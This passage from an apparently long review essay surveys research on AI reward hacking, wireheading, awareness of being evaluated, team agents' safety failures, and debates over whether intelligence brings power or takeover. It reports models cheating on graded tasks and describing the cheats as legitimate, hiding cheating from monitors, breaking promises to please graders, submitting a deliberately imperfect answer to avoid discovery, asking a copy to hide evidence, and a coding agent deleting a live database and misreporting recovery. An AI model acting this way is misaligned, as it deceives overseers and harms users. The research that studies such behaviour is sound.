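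Part of the increase may come from ability, since some earlier models couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to cheat. But the pattern also fits Turner's point that reward strengthens whatever led to it, because reinforcement learning on code gives models many chances to score highly by taking shortcuts. Rogero describes a study by OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research that also supports Turner's point. In it, o3 strongly favoured what the grader would reward over what people wanted when the two conflicted, and did so more as training went on.

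Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also varied how long models could reason before acting. All six models cheated somewhat more at high reasoning effort than at low, although for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. If cheating were a careless slip, more time to think should have reduced it. But the two Claude models cheated as much or more when they didn't reason at all. Thinking longer seems to make a model more effective at whatever it is already inclined to do, and it rarely changes the inclination.

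### Instructions and other remedies

Asking o3 not to cheat had almost no effect, but instructions have worked better in other studies. Roth and colleagues found that forbidding hacks reduced them in every model they tested, though not to zero. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models not to use the specific trick that each setting made possible. This lowered the average cheating rate for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low, and brought cheating in the sales setting close to zero. Telling models to skip any task that couldn't be done also helped in some settings. Nearly all models stopped inventing the missing summary, and even Grok 4 invented it only 7 percent of the time.

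Why this works is less clear. A specific rule may tell a model something it hadn't realised about what the user wants, which would mean that some of the earlier cheating was misunderstanding. Or the model may have known already, and the rule made it give the user's wishes more weight. BaitBench suggests that both happen, since its rule changed what some agents did but only what others wrote.

Specific rules also have the weakness that Yudkowsky saw in wishes, which is that they cover only what their writer thought of. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could name each trick because they had built the settings, and they expect weaker results in real use, where nobody knows all the tricks.

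General advice that works in a small trial may not work in other tests, either. In an early trial, Prasad and colleagues found cheating in two of three runs of Claude Opus 4.6. After they added one line asking the model to keep a record of its experiments, they found cheating in none of three runs. All the agents in BaitBench had to keep such a record, but more than half of the judgements still found cheating.

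Developers can also change the training by penalising the model whenever a monitor catches it cheating. METR warned against relying on this, because it rewards the model equally for not cheating and for cheating in ways the monitor misses. Rogero cites experiments at OpenAI in which models under this kind of pressure kept cheating but stopped mentioning it in their reasoning. METR prefers to use the monitor to find flaws in the scoring program and then fix them, so that the shortcut no longer raises the score. This avoids teaching the model to hide its cheating, but it takes more work, and a more capable model may find flaws that developers missed.

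Anthropic found that a model that learned to cheat in training, known as reward hacking, also became more likely to deceive people, interfere with monitoring and sabotage safety research. Rewarding good answers in ordinary conversation removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complicated tasks. *Inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable, worked better. The idea is that a model with permission to cheat isn't disobeying anyone when it does, so training doesn't strengthen disobedience along with cheating. Rogero notes that researchers don't understand well why it works and have found gaps in it, and that Anthropic recommends it only alongside other safeguards.

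If what a model learns depends on whether it had permission, then its understanding of what people want has some influence on its objective, which is part of what the optimists hoped for. But that influence can also be harmful, because a model rewarded for knowingly breaking some rules may learn to break others.

### The newest models

In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. METR was trying to measure the length of the tasks, in human working time, that the model could complete in 50% of attempts. The result was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success (METR 2026). METR didn't consider either figure a sound measure of the model's ability.

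METR nevertheless found it reassuring that the cheating was easy to see and that OpenAI had detected and reported similar incidents itself, which suggests that the company would also notice more dangerous behaviour. METR said it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to avoid detection. In one incident that OpenAI reported, the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour.

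Five months later, a newer model appeared to behave much better. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks with tempting shortcuts. It cheated about 10 percent of the time on average, against about 30 percent for the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5, and almost never outside two of the tasks. When it did cheat, Fable 5.2 falsely described its solutions as legitimate, giving numbers that differed from those in the code. Because of these descriptions, the cheating runs at first looked like grading errors.

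peralice took one of the tasks on which Fable 5.2 cheated and added a sentence at the start saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 percent to 7, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 percent to 53.

The sentence mentioned that someone was studying the model's behaviour, but didn't say that the shortcut was wrong or ask the model to avoid it. A model that saw nothing wrong with the shortcut would have had little reason to give it up after reading that. The drop is therefore better evidence than any later answer that Fable 5.2 could tell, while it was choosing, that people would object. It also shows that this knowledge can affect what the model does, at least when it expects to be watched. However, the sentence may have just reminded the model to think about its conduct. And peralice calls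 the results very tentative, since they come from a couple of days' work and the effect of the sentence was measured on a single task.

Anthropic's own tests suggest that Claude Mythos 5.2 often takes into account whether it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's report on this model, which was released together with Fable 5.2. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for cases where the model treated a situation as a test and let that affect a substantive choice. It found such cases in 43 percent of the transcripts from its behavioural audit, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. As cheema objects, Anthropic hardly says whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, so we can't assume that a low rate of cheating in a test of this model would hold in its ordinary work.

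## 2024–2026: tests of wireheading and of foresight about one's own actions

An agent wireheads when it takes control of its own reward signal, which goes further than cheating on a test. For a long time, most work on wireheading was theory about imaginary agents, such as the ones with a delusion box. Researchers have now given real learning systems the means to wirehead.

### Models that mark their own work

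Developers increasingly have language models judge their own answers during training. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) asked what happens when the grade a model gives its own work is also its reward.

They began with a lemma. Suppose that rewards run from 0 to 1, that one action always brings a reward of 1, and that the agent can take this action at every step. Suppose too that honest work brings at most *r* per step on average, where *r* is less than 1. The agent multiplies the value of a reward by γ for every step it has to wait. An agent that always seizes the signal then gets

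1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ).

An agent that works honestly for one step, and does as well as it possibly can afterwards, gets at most

*r* + γ / (1 − γ).

The difference is at least 1 − *r*. For example, if γ is 0.9 and honest work gives a reward of 0.7, seizing the signal is worth 10, while taking the honest step is worth at most 0.7 + 9 = 9.7. The agent therefore loses at least 0.3 by taking the honest step.

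The result holds even if γ is 0, so that the agent maximises only its next reward. Short-sightedness stopped the agent from seizing the signal in the earlier example, where doing so took five steps, but it gives no protection when seizing the signal works at once. The lemma therefore applies much better to a system that writes its own grades than to one that would have to break into a guarded computer. It also covers only which behaviour earns the most, not whether an agent will find that behaviour.

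To see whether models would find it, Africa and Ting trained two small ones, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles in a sentence. They used three training conditions:

- **Control:** an outside score of the answer is the reward.
- **Honest:** the model also grades its own answer, but the outside score is still the reward.
- **Selfgrade:** the model's grade is the reward.

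On summaries, the reward in the Selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the Control condition both were about 0.20. (Accuracy here measures how far the wording overlaps with a reference summary, so even a good summary scores well below 1.)

Some of this grade inflation was ordinary overconfidence. In the Honest condition, where a high grade earned nothing, models graded their summaries about 0.55 above their accuracy, compared with about 0.92 in the Selfgrade condition. Making the grade count as reward added roughly 0.37. The effect was smaller on tasks where right and wrong answers are clearer. Grades for the film reviews were about 0.20 too high, and Mistral still got 75 percent of its sums right while inflating its grades.

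The models need not have understood any of this, because training would make a model that happened to write a high grade more likely to write another. The Selfgrade reward didn't depend on the quality of the summary, so training didn't reward better summaries. The experiment is good evidence that developers shouldn't let a model set its own reward, but it provides little evidence about whether a model that understood its reward would choose to take control of it. Africa and Ting expect that larger models might resist the temptation to inflate their grades, or might inflate them more subtly. They also warn that a model aware of how people use its grades could inflate them for other reasons, such as to influence whether its developers release it.

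### Tampering that doesn't pay

The lemma holds only if tampering repeatedly yields the maximum reward. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested a reward that limits how much an agent can gain by tampering.

Metoyer's agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid. Besides a reward for reaching the goal, it gets an internal one modelled on hunger. It has three needs: to see something new, to pick something up and to open a door. Each need starts at 0.5 and grows slowly until the agent does something to relieve it. The agent's total drive is the sum of the squares of its needs, which is 3 × 0.5² = 0.75 at the start, and its internal reward at each step is the amount by which the drive falls. Over an episode, these rewards add up to the starting drive minus the final drive, so the agent can never collect more than 0.75 from them.

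Metoyer then gave some agents an extra action that sets all three needs to zero. Using it on the first step gives the full reward of 0.75. After that, it only returns the reward the agent has lost since the last reset. For example, if each need grows by 1/160 per step, then 16 steps after a reset each need is 0.1 and the drive is 0.03. The agent has lost 0.03, which it can recover by using the action again. Walking to the goal in 17 steps, a typical shortest route, gives about 0.98. The best plan is to tamper once or twice and then solve the task.

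The agents didn't learn that plan. Agents with the extra action solved the task in 2 of 80 runs, while agents without it solved it in 71 of 80 from the same random starting points. In a second grid task, agents with the action solved 0 of 20 runs and agents without it solved all 20. Agents that received only the reward for reaching the goal solved the first task in 11 of 20 runs, so a satisfaction signal that the agent could fill by itself was worse than no signal.

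These agents failed by the standard of their own reward. They collected about 0.7 per episode, with later rewards counted slightly less, when the best solutions yielded at least 1.46. They pressed the button on 6 to 27 percent of steps, compared with 14 percent for an agent acting at random, and their other choices were also close to random. Metoyer cautiously concludes that the learning algorithm failed to learn the task, not that it learned to tamper. Part of the reason may be that the reward for relieving a need normally guides the agent. Picking up the key gives a reward of 0.25 when the need it relieves is at 0.5, but almost none if the agent has just set that need to zero.

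A small charge for each press solved the problem.

| Cost of each press | Runs solved, out of 20 | Typical share of steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 | 0.0% |

Metoyer predicted before the experiment that a cost of 0.1 would not be enough, and lists this prediction among the 9 of 23 hypotheses that the results did not support.

A better planner among Metoyer's agents would take its 0.75 in internal reward and then go on to the goal, because the cap on that reward leaves the task worth doing. This nearly fits the optimists' view that a clever enough agent would see that seizing its reward is pointless. With Africa and Ting's reward, however, a better planner would give itself the maximum score every time.

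### The old gridworlds with new agents

The same contrast appears in the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of games that researchers designed in 2017 to test the safety of learning agents. In several of the games, the agent receives a reward, while a hidden score measures how well it did what the designers wanted. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned the games into text and gave them to language models.

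One game is a simple version of the delusion box. The agent should water tomatoes, but it can also use a bucket that makes every tomato look watered. GPT-5-mini earned a reward of 13.3 but a hidden score of only 3.4, as one would expect if it sometimes used the bucket. The maximum reward is about 55, so it didn't use the bucket thoroughly. Qwen3-235B-Instruct's reward and hidden score were both 5.0.

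These numbers don't show that a model knowingly chose to make the tomatoes look watered instead of watering them, because Çağatan and Zhao gave the models a map and a list of actions but no description of the goal or the reward. They tested how much this mattered with a boat race, in which the agent is supposed to complete laps but can earn reward by stepping on and off a single arrow. Qwen3-235B-Instruct had a hidden score of −9.1 without instructions and 22.0 when told to complete laps. A version of the model that reasons at length before acting scored 48.4 without being told to complete laps. So misunderstanding the task accounts for some of the failure, and better reasoning can apparently remove more of that failure than an explicit instruction does.

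Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on the reward. Before training, these models did badly by both measures. In the boat race, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models learned to step back and forth on an arrow, which earned a reward of about 22 and a hidden score near 0. Full laps would have earned a reward of about 50, so, as with Metoyer's agents, the shortcut was a poor choice even for maximizing reward. The models found the nearest reward immediately, and training reinforced going after it before they had ever tried a lap. Prompts that urged them to explore, a longer memory of past moves and finer credit for individual steps didn't fix this.

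In another, less encouraging game, a supervisor punishes the agent for taking a shortcut, but only when the supervisor is present. When the supervisor is absent, the shortcut earns more reward, and the trained models took it. The 14-billion-parameter model reached a reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25. Searching more widely would help an agent discover laps in the boat race, but here it would help the agent discover exactly when it can take the shortcut without being punished.

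### Do the largest models think about reward?

None of these experiments required a model to have a concept of reward. *Physics of RL*, an essay on how reward-seeking might emerge, points out that a model could, in the extreme case, just memorise a table of good actions for every training task. But large models have been trained on a lot of text about how developers train AI, and some write about it while they work.

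OpenAI examined this in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), which uses "metagaming" to mean any reasoning about grading or monitoring that is not part of the task as given. For example, a model working on an impossible programming task reasoned about whether hidden tests would catch its workaround.

The researchers looked at versions of o3 saved during its *capability training*, which teaches skills such as programming and comes before any safety training. Metagaming increased on tests of both skill and conduct. On tests of conduct, the share of answers in which o3 remarked that it might be taking such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent, although it had not trained on tasks of that kind. Longer reasoning can't explain the whole increase, since metagaming also grew on a task where the reasoning barely changed in length.

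A model that writes about a grader might still not act on those thoughts. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested this by training two copies of the same model to hold different beliefs, each on its own set of thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. In one set, OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. The other set swaps these preferences. The documents describe what each party prefers but not how a model behaves, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

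Both copies then faced a programming task that they could finish only with a certain editing tool, which they had to promise a supervisor not to use.

| Stage of o3's capability training | Broke the promise when it believed the grader wanted the task done | Broke the promise when it believed the grader wanted honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

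A model that sided with the leadership would have shown the opposite pattern. Højmark and colleagues got similar results with trivial preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 tests, later versions increasingly sided with the grader against users, leadership or an invented European law. The models' choices changed much less over training when two of those others conflicted with each other, so o3 had not merely become more willing to obey whoever it had read about.

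This is strong evidence that beliefs about the grader influenced the model's behaviour and that capability training strengthened that influence. The evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and the models had not yet had safety training. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's reports, which contain signs of the same thing in newer models. Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity showed awareness of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's writing mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, unwritten reasoning about graders increased during training. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward.

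This tendency can persist even in a very simple test. In *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, the prompt asks for one kind of number while a line of data hints that a different kind will earn reward. The late version of o3 followed the hint more often than the early version or the finished product. It followed the hint when the line mentioned a "score" or "grade" but not a "cost", and it worked out the hint even in a programming language known for being unreadable. It sometimes still followed the hint when told that doing so would be misaligned or that a person would review its reasoning. In some cases it decided that the threat of review was a bluff.

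It is still unclear whether such a model pursues reward for its own sake or scores well to protect some other aim. In the discussion of the toy environment, one researcher says of the model, "we can't tell what it is". The difference matters because a model with another aim has no reason to please graders once they can no longer affect it.

The essay *models may behave differently in graded episodes* takes a more deflationary view, distinguishing reflexes that reward has instilled from the flexible pursuit of reward. It reports that models in everyday use keep up annoying habits, such as presenting failures as successes, even when the user obviously dislikes them. A model that was pursuing approval would adapt. In a debate about the essay, a defender of the work on metagaming replied that the experiment with invented documents shows models adapting to what they think the grader wants, which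 the essay's author had already accepted. Both accounts can be true if flexible pursuit is more common on tasks that resemble training and reflexes are more common elsewhere.

A model that breaks a promise to please its grader is not yet wireheading, because it does not tamper with the grader. But the two behaviors may be connected. Metoyer cites a 2024 experiment by Carson Denison and colleagues in which language models trained on tasks with exploitable flaws could go on to tamper with their own reward.

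### Predicting oneself

To please a grader, a model has to predict what the grader will approve. It may be much worse at predicting itself.

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder, James Chua and colleagues trained a language model to answer questions about what it would do in imagined situations, such as whether it would pick a short-term or a long-term option. They also trained a second model on the first model's actual choices and asked it the same questions. The first model generally predicted its own behaviour better than the second model did, which suggests it had some information about itself that was not in the record of its past choices. It had this advantage for simple choices but not for more complicated tasks.

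Models can also report tendencies that nobody has described to them. For *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Jan Betley, Xuchan Bao and colleagues trained models to prefer risky economic options or to write insecure code, using examples that never named the tendency. The models nevertheless described themselves as fond of risk, or said that their code was insecure. But some of the models METR tested claimed they would never cheat and then did. A model may accurately report a trait that training has made very strong and still be wrong about what it will do under pressure.

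Predicting its own end is even harder for a system like AIXI, which cannot represent the computer under the anvil as itself. A language model has read about computers and off-switches, but it may not recognise its own. One of the gridworlds contains a tile that may shut the agent down, and the designers want it neither to avoid nor to disable the tile. Qwen3-235B-Thinking had an excellent hidden score of 41.3 in this game, but when Çağatan and Zhao read its reasoning, they found that it had mistaken the tile for something to collect. After the shutdown, it concluded that the object "must have been picked up".

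The model looked willing to accept shutdown because it did not foresee it. A model's behaviour can show whether it accepts shutdown only if the model understands what the tile does, as a more capable one presumably would. The more capable model could easily score worse.

### Failing to predict an effect

An agent that does damage may have failed to predict it, neglected to check, or predicted it and given it too little weight. These failures call for different remedies, and greater ability does not affect them equally.

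Of these failures, the failure to predict what one's own actions will do shrinks most clearly as models become more capable. In a gridworld with lava in an unfamiliar place, GPT-5-mini understood what lava was but sometimes misjudged its own position and walked into it. It scored −34.1 on average, where the maximum was about 40. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored −54.7, while the version that reasons at length scored −6.5. Training helped further, and models of every size that Çağatan and Zhao trained learned to do well at this game.

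The results of the island game were less clear-cut. Entering the water and reaching the goal both end an episode, and the smaller models came to treat water as the goal. Drowning quickly also lost them less reward than wandering about, so training reinforced the mistake, and more practice alone would not correct it. Only the 14-billion-parameter model learned to reach the real goal, and only in one of its runs.

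Side effects are harder to score, because the agent must predict an effect and recognise that people would mind it. In a box-pushing game, the designers want the agent to avoid moves it can't undo. All four large models had hidden scores 6 to 10 points below their rewards, and the one with the most elaborate reasoning had the largest gap. Nobody had told the models that irreversible moves were bad, so the gap could come from failing to foresee that the box would get stuck or from seeing no reason to avoid it.

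### Failing to check

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. According to his public account, he had told the agent to make no further changes, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives and companies. When he questioned it, the agent wrote that it had panicked on seeing empty results and had ignored his instructions. It also told him that he could not recover the data, but he tried and succeeded.

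The agent's story about panic is poor evidence of what happened, because a model asked to explain itself will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. When the agent made its mistaken claim about recovery, it stated a guess as fact, though it could have checked whether a backup worked, as Lemkin did. Replit announced that it would separate development databases from live ones, so that an agent working on a program could not destroy users' data even if it failed to foresee the effects of its actions.

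The most careful study of checking concerns agents that work together. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked Claude models to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and sending one home costs $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost below $1,000. It couldn't do both, because 28 of the 100 patients in the final test had sepsis. The program had to treat at least 27 of them, so the lowest possible average cost was $1,445 per patient.

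In some runs a single agent wrote the whole program, and in others a manager divided the work among eight programmers, all using the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for a single agent. The difference was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with the older Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

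Another language model read the transcripts to find out why. Teams of Mythos Preview tested the finished program less often than single agents, noticed harm to patients less often and were less likely to try to fix the harm they did notice. Srinivasan and colleagues call this *diffusion of responsibility*, after the finding that bystanders are less likely to help in an emergency when other people are present. Each programmer had an assigned part, and nobody was responsible for problems with the whole program. Keeping to an assigned part is often sensible, because an agent that rewrites its colleagues' work can cause other problems.

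Their statistics suggest that checking was the smaller part of the problem. Single agents scored about 24 points higher on safety than teams across all the models.

| What the comparison takes into account | Remaining advantage of a single agent |
|---|---|
| Only which model the agents used | 24.1 points |
| Also whether anyone tested the finished program | 18.4 points |
| Also whether anyone noticed harm to patients | 16.8 points |
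| Also whether anyone tried to fix it | 3.9 points |

The largest drop comes with the last row, so the teams seem to have lost more by leaving known problems alone than by not looking for them. This division is rough, because the behaviours tend to occur together and adding them in a different order could change the result. The two aims also conflicted by design. A team that caught fewer cases saved money, as its instructions partly asked, so a low safety score is not simply a mistake.

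More capable models don't reliably check better when they work in teams. Mythos Preview had the largest gap between solo and team performance on the sepsis task but the smallest on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. Its gap on the news task was 3 points, while the other models' gaps were 12 to 17 points. A gap can also grow because a better model does better alone, even if its teams do no worse. Diffusion of responsibility explained the results less clearly on the news task than on the sepsis task.

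Changing the organisation helped more consistently than changing the model. Group chats and reviews by other agents did not reliably close the gap. Teams did best when the manager wrote down what safety required of the whole system and gave one programmer the authority to fix anything that fell short. The document improved safety without making teams test more often, apparently because it led each programmer to make more cautious choices. All the models came from one company, and each team used only a single model.

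### Foreseeing an effect and going ahead

The two sides in the old dispute care most about the case of an agent that foresees harm and causes it anyway. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions, and that its internal activity indicated it knew these were transgressions. The late version of o3 was also sometimes explicit about its transgressions. In one run, it called its plan a deception and a broken promise in its private reasoning, then carried it out.

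Foresight can even make the outcome worse. Højmark and colleagues describe a case from Anthropic's tests of an earlier Mythos model, which had gained access to the correct answers without permission. The model predicted that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks", so it handed in a deliberately imperfect solution to avoid discovery.

OpenAI's study of o3 allows a rough test of whether this failure shrinks as models improve. Over capability training, the model reasoned more and more about who might be watching and what they would reward. But in a task where it could falsify a survey about its own attitudes to power, its rate of misaligned actions rose and fell, ending close to where it began.

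The training that followed had mixed effects. In a task that tempts the model to falsify safety records, misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent between the late version and the finished product, and metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent. In another task, where a good score would have led to restrictions on the model and so gave it a reason to fail on purpose, misaligned actions rose from 1.7 to 10.8 percent and metagaming from 23.5 to 54.5 percent. OpenAI acknowledges that the improvement in the first task could mean either that the model learned to behave well for the right reasons or that it learned not to write down its thoughts about being watched.

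Newer models seem to do better on some measures. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 took risky actions on its own initiative less often than Sonnet 4.6. It also found that Sonnet 5's internal activity largely distinguishes tests from real use, although this had only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

Some of the remaining cases may have little to do with calculation. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* reports that it is easy to get Claude Opus to see that a user dislikes being told that failed work has succeeded, but nearly impossible to get it to stop making such claims. On this account, the model correctly predicts the user's reaction but acts out of habit, without weighing that prediction against anything, so a better understanding of the user wouldn't help.

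## 2007–2026: intelligence and power told apart

A model that knowingly breaks a rule in a test does little harm if it can affect only the test, but a system with the same habit could do a great deal of harm if it ran a bank or a hospital. The danger therefore depends on power as well as motive. Many people assume that power comes with intelligence, partly because a popular definition of intelligence makes the two hard to tell apart.

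### A formula for intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a measure that would work for people, dogs, flies and chatbots alike. An IQ score ranks a person against other people, which is little use for machines whose performance might differ by many orders of magnitude. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter looked for what existing definitions had in common and concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ...". They turned this into a formula:

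Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

- π is the agent, meaning a complete rule for what it does after anything it might have observed.
- μ is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward. The sum runs over every environment that a computer program could produce, as long as the total reward stays within a fixed limit.
- V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
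- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so 2^(−K(μ)) gives simpler environments more weight.
- Υ, a capital upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

Suppose one environment takes 5 bits to describe and another takes 10, so their weights are 1/32 and 1/1,024. An agent that earns 0.6 in the simpler environment and 0 in the other scores about 0.0188. An agent that earns 0.5 in the simpler one and a perfect 1 in the other scores about 0.0166.

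AIXI gets the highest possible score. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) points out that nobody can apply the formula directly to real agents. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to simplicity. An environment with courts and stock markets probably takes a long program to describe, so the simplicity weighting has the odd result that doing well there would add almost nothing to an agent's score.

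The formula also has no term for what anybody meant. Legg and Hutter used rewards because a tester can't explain a goal to an animal, and a machine might not understand an explanation either. They acknowledged that this mixes how well the subject solves the task with how well it works out what the task is. Understanding people raises an agent's score wherever it helps the agent earn reward, but wanting what they want raises it only where the reward depends on that. The boat that circled a lagoon for points outscored human players, so by this measure it was more intelligent than they were in that environment. Where an agent can take control of its own reward signal, one that does so scores higher than one that earns less reward by doing the intended task.

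### Rulers and physicists

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to define intelligence in much the same way, as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) recounts that someone asked him whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel thinks all three are clever, but that nobody who imagines a superintelligence imagines a greater version of them. He adds that Stalin would be the most intelligent person who ever lived by this definition.

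Legg and Hutter had noticed a similar problem with animals. If survival or number of offspring were the test, they wrote, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth. Their formula avoids this problem because every agent faces the same environments with the same actions available. A dictator who gets his way through an army gets no credit for having it. Comparing him with a clerk would require seeing how each did in both positions and in countless other situations.

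Patel's objection therefore works better against the definition as people use it in conversation, where they judge intelligence by what someone has achieved. But his main point still holds, because a score averaged over all possible environments doesn't measure how much influence an agent would gain in the actual world, where it may start without money, office or allies.

Patel also considers a narrower definition of intelligence as skill with abstract concepts and shapes. The most powerful people are not the best at this, and he suspects that extreme power has less to do with this skill than with height. He thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy mislead people about this because their designers made them to isolate and reward strategic reasoning. In real life, power comes more from the authority and trust to get many people to work together. A president is powerful because hundreds of millions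 of people regard the government as legitimate.

Intelligence may matter more for groups than for individuals. Patel cites the economist Garett Jones, who found that IQ is only modestly related to income among individuals but strongly related to success among nations. This doesn't show whether intelligence causes national success or the reverse, since prosperity also pays for schools and food that raise test scores. Patel's example is Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died poor, although having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel expects AI to gain influence in a similar way, through automated firms outcompeting others in the ordinary course of business rather than through a single system outthinking everyone.

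He claims that training AI to be good at work such as programming does little to give it power. He doesn't deny that an AI could seek power or have a politician's skills.

### One input among several

Lucas Klein, one of Patel's readers, replied that intelligence can contribute a great deal to power even if the most powerful people are not the most intelligent. He asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president.

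Some invented figures show how both observations can be true. Suppose intelligence and power both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.5, which is strong for a human trait. Someone with one-in-a-million power is about 4.75 standard deviations above average in power, and would typically be about 2.4 above average in intelligence, which is an IQ of about 136. That is far above normal, but in a population of a million, nearly 9,000 people would be more intelligent. Intelligence could therefore help a good deal in gaining power even if physicists did not run the world.

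Klein accepted that groups matter more than individuals but didn't find this reassuring. AI systems can communicate with one another more easily than with people, and a single system can copy itself and share its memories and what it has learned. Another reader imagined thousands of nearly identical copies pursuing the same goals. People have to combine the talents of many individuals, and power goes to whoever is best placed to direct them. An AI trained on the right data might have both a great physicist's understanding and a politician's feel for people.

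Copies of an AI do not necessarily work well together. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), a paper that models AI in the economy, separates competence from coordination. It calls an AI *supercompetent* if it is more competent than every human in every productive field. It calls an AI *supercooperative* if the average output per worker in a firm made up only of AIs grows without limit as the firm gets larger. Supercooperation is an absolute standard, so a supercooperative AI need not coordinate better than the best people do.

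Suppose that *n* copies together produce *n*^1.2 units of output. A thousand copies then produce about four times as much per copy as one copy working alone. If the exponent is 0.9, each copy produces only about half as much as it would alone, however intelligent it is. The Claude models that designed a sepsis program did worse on safety in teams than alone, so copies don't automatically cooperate well.

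Copies that cooperate perfectly would still need things that people control. A laboratory, a bank account or a government department belongs to somebody, and a thousand agents have no more right to use it than one does. They could try to earn the money to buy what they need, persuade people to hand it over, or break in. All three take intelligence, but they also depend on how people respond.

*AI is not normal technology*, an online essay from May 2026, offers another answer to Patel. It argues that powerful people hire the physicists because they can't do much to raise their own intelligence. The essay concludes that intelligence is necessary for power but not sufficient, since power also takes courage and goals. It adds that computers don't need courage, that people will give them goals, and that they could hire people and other AIs. But a ruler who hires physicists already has the money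 and authority to do so. The example shows powerful people buying intelligence, and they could buy an AI's services without giving it any say.

### Intelligence without control

Four years earlier, Katja Grace had collected reasons to doubt that the more intelligent party ends up in control, in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She compares Alice, a genius living in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average twenty-first-century American. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's advantage comes from what other people discovered and passed on, and from institutions that let strangers cooperate. Geniuses in Bob's society live much like everybody else.

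Her other evidence is varied:

- Elephants are far more intelligent than gnats but do not rule them.
- People with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, which is a modest advantage.
- Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world.
- The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, and the arrival of the mathematician John von Neumann did not shorten it to an afternoon.

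The comparison with elephants and gnats is one of the weaker ones, because elephants have no plan to rule gnats, and their failure to do so is little evidence about an agent that wants control. One could also object that people are too alike in intelligence for comparisons among them to reveal much. Grace answers that the range of human ability is wide, since chess programs reached the level of human amateurs in the 1950s but did not beat the world champion until 1997. But chess also supports the opposing view, because both players start with equal forces and a large difference in skill then decides nearly every game. Grace would reply that AI systems won't start with equal forces. They may lack money, allies, legal rights and a reputation for being trustworthy, and she knows of no reason why an advantage in intelligence should eventually outweigh all the others.

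Grace's comparison with the Manhattan Project is her most useful because it suggests what would change the result. A system somewhat cleverer than von Neumann is still one contributor. Grace thinks that AI systems with a combined ability only slightly above his probably could not take over the world, while systems as capable as a million present-day civilisations probably could. Copying therefore matters more than the intelligence of any single copy. She also concedes that AI would probably be better than people at absorbing recorded knowledge and at coordinating, and ends by calling existential risk from AI a reasonable concern.

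She expected that AI systems would sell their work through human owners, who would keep the proceeds, and that people might choose not to give AI much freedom to act. The first expectation has held up fairly well. The second has held up less well, since people now let agents operate their accounts, and these agents can spend their owners' money even though they own nothing themselves.

### Breaking the chain between capability and power

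The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base a policy on the gap between intelligence and power. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they say that intelligence is hard to define and that what matters is *power*, the ability to modify one's environment. Modern people differ little biologically from their distant ancestors but have far more power, because they have better knowledge and tools.

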